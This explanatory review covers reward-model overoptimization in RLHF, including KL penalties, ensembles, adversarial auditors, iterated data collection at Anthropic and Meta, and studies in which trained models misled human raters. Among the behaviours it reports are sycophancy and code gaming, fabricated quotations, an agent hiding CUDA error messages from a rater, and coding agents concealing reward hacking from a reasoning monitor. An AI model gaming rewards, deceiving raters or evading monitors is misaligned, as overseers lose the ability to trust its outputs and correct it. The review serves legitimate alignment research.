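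What the penalty compares matters more for agents that act over many steps, because a penalty on actions can miss a small change that leads to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences between the trained policy and the reference policy in how often they reach each situation. In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands), and penalties on actions did no better, at −73.4 for KL and −74.8 for χ². Penalties on situations and actions together scored −48.9 for KL and −47.6 for χ². The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

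*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a different argument to reach a χ² penalty for methods like DPO. When developers estimate rewards from limited data, the possible error on the trained policy's answers grows with the policy's χ² divergence from the reference. A χ² penalty can offset that error directly. KL divergence is never larger than χ² and is often much smaller, so it can understate the possible error.

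### Which developers still use the penalty?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the penalty as typical of RLHF in 2026, but a textbook is weak evidence of what developers do.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a predecessor of DeepSeek-V4, describes training the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single reinforcement-learning stage. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It kept the KL penalty in the objective but found that the best strength varied by domain. In some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all could improve performance.

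Dropping the KL penalty makes sense for mathematics. If a program can check the final answer, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and staying close to the old policy may only hold back unusual solutions. This reasoning does not extend to open conversation, where DeepSeek-V3.2's reward came from a model that graded answers against rubrics.

DeepSeek also corrected the way it calculates the penalty. Developers estimate KL divergence from sampled tokens, and a common estimator, K3, can give enormous weight to tokens that the current policy has made much less likely than the reference policy does. DeepSeek reports that the resulting noisy updates could make training unstable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The versions with unbiased updates always outperformed the usual one, which puts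 K3 directly into the training loss. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be applying quite different penalties, and if the penalty seems useless in an experiment, it may have been poorly implemented.

Liu, Yu and colleagues left the KL penalty out by default because it didn't improve their results, while NVIDIA's ProRL team kept it and periodically changed the reference policy.

DeepSeek's choices are weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Even a developer that reports using a KL penalty may have set its coefficient, β, so low, or replaced the reference policy so often, that the penalty offers little protection. Outsiders would need to know β, the reference policy and the final divergence before attributing a model's good behaviour to the penalty.

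## Do ensembles of reward models resist exploitation?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. To make those mistakes harder to exploit, developers train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores. If only one of the models overrates answers with many headings, such an answer will get one high score and several ordinary ones. An ensemble only works if its reward models make different mistakes.

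### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, Rₖ that k reward models give to the same answer:

mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k

worst case: min(R₁, …, Rₖ)

mean minus a variance penalty: R̄ − λ · [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (Rₖ − R̄)²]/k

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement between the reward models lowers an answer's score. Here are the three rules applied to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

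| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Better, but unusual | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Bad, exploits model 1 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | −2.58 |
| Bad, exploits all three | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Without the last row, the answer that exploits Model 1 gets the highest score from Model 1 alone and also the highest mean score, because one enormous error can outweigh two sensible scores. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty both reject that answer, but they also reject the better, unusual answer in favour of the ordinary one. With the last row included, all three ensemble rules select the answer that exploits every model.

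The worst case and the variance penalty also need scores on a common scale. A reward model that added 10 points to every answer's score would predict the same choices, but it would never give the lowest score, so it would never affect the worst-case score. Developers can prevent this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change the answers' order.

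### A test with random label errors

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiment with open models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In one condition they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

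The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. All three rules (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by about 30% without label noise and by 70% to 75% with it. The worst case and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization with or without noise, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

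With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also took a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. So a weak KL penalty can be enough with an ensemble when it wouldn't be with a single model. The extra work is moderate, since the developer only fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model, and the gains mostly levelled off after four or five copies.

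The flipped labels make this experiment more realistic than Gao and colleagues' noise-free version, but Coste and colleagues flipped them at random, whereas real raters' errors are often systematic. The gold model also scored the resulting answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred them.

### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and found ensembles less effective. They suspected that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too similar. To test this, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogue, and summarizing news articles faithfully. This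 gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

The choice of reward model mattered even though the 25 models' accuracies on held-out data typically differed by about a percentage point or less. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both in summarization of Reddit posts and in dialogue. When a reward model overrated the answer it picked, others with the same pretraining tended to overrate it too. Disagreement grew further during reinforcement learning, as the policy adapted to one reward model.

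Ensembles with different pretraining ("pretrain ensembles") therefore did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. These are the win rates for summaries of Reddit posts, using best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models and the mean rule:

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate against the model before optimization |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% |
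| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same comparisons. During reinforcement learning, its scores eventually fell for policies trained against many single reward models and some ensembles with shared pretraining. For pretrain ensembles, they fell only with the smallest models. Because this judge might share the ensembles' errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the comparisons. Its ratings still favoured ensembles over single models but revealed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's scores, so a judge trained on the same data can make a remedy look better than it is.

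The choice of rule made little difference in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, and the mean was usually at or near the top. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' result for noisy labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n tests sampled at most 64 answers per prompt, or about 3.2 nats, which may have been too little optimization to make the mean fail.

### Exploits that every member rewards

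Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the trained policies wrote. In the human comparisons for dialogue, about 8% of answers contained lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected answers. After training against a pretrain ensemble, roughly half the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. When policies were trained for faithfulness on news articles, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer claims that can be wrong.

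A simple preference among the raters can't explain the lists, because raters chose answers with and without them about equally often. The reward models had each made a similar mistake in generalizing from the comparisons. So even errors that come only from the reward models can survive in an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, but they can agree on a wrong score far from their training data. Suppose raters slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn that each extra word is worth 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points. Among summaries of similar length, these values are a small part of the score. But 500 words of padding raise the five scores by 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 points. The variance is only 0.5, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty subtracts 0.25 points from a mean gain of 10. The members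 agree because they all extrapolate the same trend, not because they were trained on very long summaries.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Using an ensemble means running every member on every answer. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averaging the copies' parameters instead of their scores. The resulting single reward model takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies. They argue that it is also more robust to wrong labels, because each copy memorizes them differently and averaging mostly keeps what the copies have in common.

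In a summarization test, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. A prompted PaLM model judged the summaries, and the same procedure had produced the training labels. Averaging more models delayed the eventual fall in quality but didn't prevent it. Parameters can be averaged this way only if the models share their pretraining, so WARM can't use the extra diversity that made pretrain ensembles more effective.

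Other methods estimate a single reward model's uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a method that developers can add to an existing reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, it derives the estimate from the model's last layer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores, with a penalty for answers whose score is uncertain. In its experiments, the policy kept improving for more than 950 training steps, longer than with the other methods tested, but the penalty's weight still had to be chosen well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to best-of-n sampling.

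All these penalties depend on uncertainty being high where the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that other methods of estimating uncertainty may fail in the same way as ensembles if those methods don't account for how far an answer is from the training data.

A different approach is to remove a known weakness from the reward model. *RRM* (2024) trains it to rely less on features unrelated to the prompt. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, this training raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 47% to 60% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that corrects for length. The chosen answers were also about a fifth shorter, but the reward model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell by about two percentage points.

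### Reward models hardened by an opponent

Developers can't correct weaknesses they don't know about, so some researchers train a model to look for them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to find answers that a fixed reward model overrates, while training a small "auditor" network to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activations. The two improved by competing with each other. The researchers then trained an ordinary policy and multiplied its reward for each answer by Aᵞ, where A is the auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is genuinely good, and γ sets the severity of the penalty.

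Among high-scoring answers, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps about 4%. (This assumes positive rewards. Multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.)

The team tested the method separately on sycophancy, excessive length and "code gaming", in which a model passes tests without properly solving the problem. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

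| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, one reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the opponent's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

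Adv-RM, an earlier method, finds suspicious answers through disagreement within an ensemble and retrains the reward model on them. Beigi and colleagues think it misses some exploits because its reward models share the biases of their training data and so agree about them. Retraining on the opponent's answers did better, which suggests the opponent found more useful examples. Using the auditor did better still, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

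These are large improvements, but the comparison is narrow. The ensemble used the mean rule, so the table doesn't show how well the worst-case rule or a variance penalty would have worked. The evaluation relied on automatic measures and GPT models, not human judges. The auditor was also fixed while the policy trained, so longer training or stronger optimization might produce answers that fool it, just as a policy can eventually exploit a retrained reward model.

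The auditor protected less well against exploits it had not been trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length detected code gaming little better than chance, although using the sycophancy auditor in training still reduced code gaming somewhat. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals and took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that, without outside evidence, evaluators and policies that adapt to each other may converge on the same blind spots.

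### Errors that come from the raters

The remedies so far mainly address reward-model error. To see why more members don't help with rater error, write the score from member i as

Rᵢ = q + b + eᵢ,

where q is the answer's true quality, b is the raters' error about it, and eᵢ is the member's own error in predicting the raters. The mean is q + b plus the average of the eᵢ. The worst case is q + b plus the lowest eᵢ. The variance doesn't contain b at all, because b is the same for every member and cancels out. If raters overrate a confident wrong answer by 2 points, every accurate member will overrate it by 2 points, and no rule for combining their scores can detect this from the scores alone.

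Even the members' own errors don't average out completely. If each eᵢ has variance 1 and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.6 for five members and still about 0.5 for a thousand. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.28 for five members. Making five reward models more different can therefore reduce the variance more than adding hundreds of similar ones.

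*Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives an example of a shared preference that robust reward models failed to remove. It tested WARM, RRM and a third design, InfoRM, on a task in which training amplified an unwanted bias in the policy's answers. All three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones, and the bias grew under PPO with each, much faster with WARM than with the other two.

Combining reward models from different developers might let one model catch what another misses, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and an answer designed to exploit reward models. On average, they preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. Their weaknesses varied by type of exploit, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types. However, one type of exploit caused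 severe failures in more than one model family.

Different raters could help more, because they might change b itself. Suppose three groups of raters each approve 40% of false answers. They would unanimously approve only 6.4% of false answers if their mistakes were independent, but 40% if the same answers fooled everyone. Medical specialists may well catch a popular misconception that other raters miss, but people from many backgrounds can all like fluent, confident prose. Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé and their colleagues trained all the members of each ensemble on the same comparisons, so their experiments don't show how much different raters would help.

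Rater groups can also disagree because they want different things. One may want a blunt answer and another a gentle one. A worst-case rule would give each group a veto and could favour bland answers that nobody much dislikes.

Gathering different evidence is probably more useful than having different people look at the same evidence. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, an agent hid error messages from a rater who saw only a log. Any number of raters reading that log could miss that the installation had failed, but running a program that uses CUDA would reveal it.

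The result also depends on how developers combine that evidence with the other scores. Suppose four reward models trained on ordinary ratings give a false answer 3 points each, and a fifth evaluator, which checks sources, gives it 0. All five give a true answer 2 points. The mean still ranks the false answer higher, by 2.4 to 2. The worst-case score ranks the true answer higher, by 2 to 0, as does the mean with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, by 2 to 1.68. But under a worst-case rule, the source checker can also block a true answer whenever it fails to find the right source, and the rule doesn't help with claims that no available source can settle.

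## Does collecting new comparisons keep the reward model accurate?

KL penalties and ensembles work with the comparisons developers already have, but developers can also collect new ones. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong test, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training, and it missed faults that appeared later. If raters also judge what the policy does after training, developers can correct the reward model where it is wrong.

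Training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, many of them unlike the reward model's training data. In iterated or online RLHF, raters compare pairs of these answers, developers refit the reward model on the raters' choices, and training resumes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, explains that the reward model is less reliable at high scores because it has learned little about good answers. The first comparisons come from the initial model, whose answers mostly earn low scores.

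*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a correction in the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users who wrote in Hindi sometimes got replies in English, or an English translation they hadn't asked for. The reward model was biased towards English replies to Hindi prompts. Meta's developers collected extra comparisons to correct this bias, and changed the data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On a hard test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%.

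In a hypothetical case where the reward model scores an English reply 1 point above a Hindi one, ideal training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the English reply by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If 95% of raters then choose the Hindi reply, a refitted reward model scores that reply higher by ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points, and training raises the odds of the Hindi reply instead. Meta's developers made several changes at once, so their result doesn't show how much the new comparisons contributed. The fault was also easy to catch, since any rater who reads Hindi can see it immediately.

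### Weekly rounds in 2022 and 2023

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week. The researchers had first split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy's answers similar scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers attributed the gap to too little data about high-scoring answers.

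In each round they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers. They then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

A controlled test compared two policies trained with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons all came from early models. The other's were an even mixture of comparisons from early models, from answers selected by a reward model, and from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit of collecting new comparisons doesn't come only from having more data.

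The reward model trained on all the data was still less accurate on the newest answers. It predicted 74% of choices correctly for the early models, 70% for the selected answers and 67% for the iterated policies. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign of progress, because better answers are harder to tell apart. That difficulty also means later rounds need more judgments per pair of answers. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, about 11 judgments are enough to be fairly confident which answer most raters prefer, but if only 55% do, it takes about 400.

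*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. Before training each new version, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

The model's measured improvement depended on the judge. Meta's reward models rated it above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. GPT-4 gave it a smaller lead, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human evaluators, who judged helpfulness on about 4,000 prompts, preferred the largest model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties. We would expect this pattern if training had raised the reward model's scores more than people's opinion of the answers, although the prompts differed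 between these tests.

Meta also checked for overoptimization with a second reward model, trained on public data, and did not see the two models diverge. Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent divergence, but doesn't describe a comparison without them.

### What to keep between rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what developers should carry over from one round to the next. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. Each round produced new comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

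After one round, the gold score collapsed at KL divergences above about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergences, whether the researchers fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, only the newest ones, or a fixed-size sample from every round. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage must come from four times as much data. But the other two methods used no more data than the first round and still prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons help even without a larger dataset.

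Keeping the old reward models was less useful. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters from all rounds did about as well as using the newest model alone. By the fourth round, ensembles of 160-million-parameter models came close to the results of pooling all the data.

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable, although it gives up the progress made in earlier rounds. Continuing from the previous policy led to overoptimization in the second round. The policy didn't recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of older and newer parameters improved the average steadily but didn't fix the worst runs.

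The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method. In each round, the proxy's scores matched the gold scores well near the answers it had been fitted to, then diverged as training moved the policy further away. Refitting therefore extends the range of answers that the reward model scores reliably, but that range is still limited. The models were small, and because the gold model supplied the labels, the experiment did not test the effects of rater error.

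### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that developers of production systems usually keep updating their preference data, reward models and safety policies rather than running the RLHF pipeline just once. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta built 15 versions of its chat model between January 2024 and April 2025 and tested new versions on randomly chosen users.

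Nie and colleagues checked reward models from four dates against comparisons from each of four batches. These are the percentages of annotators' choices that each one predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
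| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that predicted about 72% of choices in its own batch predicted only 56% to 62% in the next one. Refitting restored the accuracy without reducing it on older batches. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting live with a character, the September reward model was no more accurate than guessing for any later batch. The product and its users were also changing, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop.

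Regularly refitting the reward model on new comparisons did not stop the developers from overoptimizing version 12. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Time or activity per engaged user fell by 2.9%, and the number of people engaging barely changed. To limit optimization within a round, the developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% by the reward model's scores and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

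### What a new batch can miss

A policy can change faster than raters can label its answers. In *Llama 2*, a PPO run for the largest model took between 200 and 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, while new comparisons arrived weekly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model in every training round with information from the policy's internal activations. This is much faster than waiting for raters, but the activations contain no new human judgments of the answers. Larger batches of comparisons also have diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues estimate that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

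A batch of new comparisons may contain no examples of a rare exploit. With 5,000 comparisons, raters see 10,000 answers. In Kwa and colleagues' most extreme illustration, the policy used its exploit in about one answer in 63,000, so a random batch would have an 85% chance of containing no example. Developers could find that particular exploit by scoring a million answers automatically and sending raters the highest-scoring ones. This wouldn't help find faults in answers with ordinary scores, or faults that appear only in response to prompts missing from the sample.

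Reward model scores can also be a poor guide to which prompts need attention. Nie and colleagues found that selecting prompts with low average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model tended to give longer conversations lower scores. Selecting prompts whose answers received widely varying scores worked better.

Each new batch also contains traces of earlier models. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The developers addressed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions. For the social chatbot, the prompts themselves included earlier replies. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the policy's average rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training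 steps. They conclude that the policy was copying the style of the conversation so far. (The reward model may also have favoured the sort of cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis.)

An exploit can also return in a form that is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues recount a study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read coding agents' written reasoning and caught many cases of reward hacking. When the researchers used the monitor in training, agents could learn to continue the exploit while keeping their intentions out of their written reasoning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that updating the reward model changes the objective, and the policy then adapts to the new one.

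### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Users provide far more feedback than a company could afford to buy, and they react to conversations they wanted to have. They know what they were trying to do and may find out later whether the advice worked, while annotators have to guess what a stranger wanted. But developers can show an annotator two answers to the same prompt, ask specific questions and choose which faults to investigate. A user's thumbs-up usually concerns one answer and may have little to do with its quality.

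Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions broadly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better, but the researchers judged them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up as they left, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model learned to associate flattery with approval. Some predictions depended more on how happy the user already seemed than on the latest reply.

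Meta therefore used annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and user reactions only as an extra score when selecting answers for fine-tuning. In the earlier experiment with Love reactions, a chatbot began ending conversations unnecessarily, which suggests that this caution was sensible.

Annotators' judgments are also noisy. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each comparison. When tested against one randomly chosen annotator's judgments, a reward model's accuracy hardly improved with training, staying at around 59% to 60%. On comparisons where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. The improvement was about the same whether the model trained only on unanimous judgments or on a single random judgment for each pair. Random disagreement therefore did little damage to training, but it hid the improvement in tests that used one annotator's judgments.

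In this project, annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta measured success by how much people used the chatbot. Neither the rankings nor the usage data was meant to show whether the answers were true or good for the user.

### When raters don't see the fault

New labels correct the reward model only if raters notice what is wrong. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Training on their choices should lead the reward model to score the wrong answer higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41 points. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of this estimate from about 0.20 points to 0.02, but the wrong answer still ranks higher.

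With β = 0.1, ideal training on this difference multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The factor stays at 58 if every round restarts from the original policy, but rises to 58², or more than 3,000, if the second round starts from the trained policy and uses it as the new reference. Wolf and colleagues recommend restarting to protect against reward-model error, and it would also keep this rater error from compounding.

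Successive rounds also change which faults remain. If a model has 80 faults that raters notice and 20 that they don't, and each round removes half of the noticeable ones, five of those are left after four rounds, alongside all 20 of the others. The model has fewer faults than before, but raters now miss 80% of them instead of 20%. Nie and colleagues call their process self-correcting, and many problems did shrink, but these were problems that the developers had noticed and were measuring. Unnecessary refusals to users, for example, fell from over 20% to under 5%.

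Sometimes the problem is the question raters are asked. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and choose the *more* harmful of two answers. The model could learn from this data what to avoid, but little about how to refuse well, for instance by explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of a harmful plan. More comparisons of this kind would not have fixed that, so the researchers proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

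## Do trained models mislead the human raters themselves?

Raters with limited time will accept some wrong answers from any model. Training on their judgments could make this worse by teaching the model to write wrong answers that are harder to recognize. Testing this requires tasks with known answers, raters who don't know them, and outputs from the same model before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment with reading comprehension and programming tasks.

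### Readers with three minutes, programmers with ten

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a dataset of algorithmic exercises. A DeepSeek model of the same size wrote a Python program for each problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

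The raters were 35 readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 students but dismissed those who cheated, were careless or simply accepted the model's arguments. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments. Readers, for example, got $3 for a correct one and $1.50 for a wrong one. Raters stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each dataset without knowing which version of the model had produced them, and nobody saw the same question twice.

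The researchers trained the models with PPO on three signals. For one reading model, they fitted a general reward model to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. For another, they fitted a task-specific reward model to people's judgments, made without a time limit, of arguments about QuALITY questions. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they imitated how raters check programs. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This signal had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between one student and another.

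| Training signal | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. After task-specific training, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

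The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't account for this either. The programming result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) because it rests on ten students, while both reading results are much clearer (p = 0.003). People didn't try less hard with the trained models. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

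Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself and had raters judge 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, raters' approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect signals. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model's errors more convincing, and the effect depends on what the training rewards.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

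The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained model was better at it. In one case the trained model argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater commented that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also quoted real sentences selectively. It argued more consistently than the untrained model, which might start by defending option A and end by defending option B, a switch that readers noticed. The trained model's faults were more often subtle errors about cause and effect.

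The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the student tried. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students struggled to follow the logic and relied on their tests instead. It made fewer of the errors that students usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

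Most of this follows from what the training rewarded. A program that handles simple inputs earns full reward even if it fails on everything else, and a student who tries only simple inputs will approve it. Such tests show evaluators only part of what the program does, as in the cases that Lang and colleagues analysed.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method they adapted works almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. It did little better than guessing on their own model. A detector that works on deception that researchers trained in deliberately may therefore miss errors that became persuasive without anyone intending it.

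### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. They had wanted to build on the work, and at first their own run with the general reward model gave the expected result, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. But the trained model answered almost every question with the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The published version of the model from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

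The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, it said no in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story.

Under these conditions a model can learn little except persuasion. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for a persuasive argument. A model that has read the story can earn all 3 points, but one that hasn't will be right half the time whatever it does, so it can improve its score only by arguing better. A reward model that has never seen the story also can't reliably give the 2 points to the right answer.

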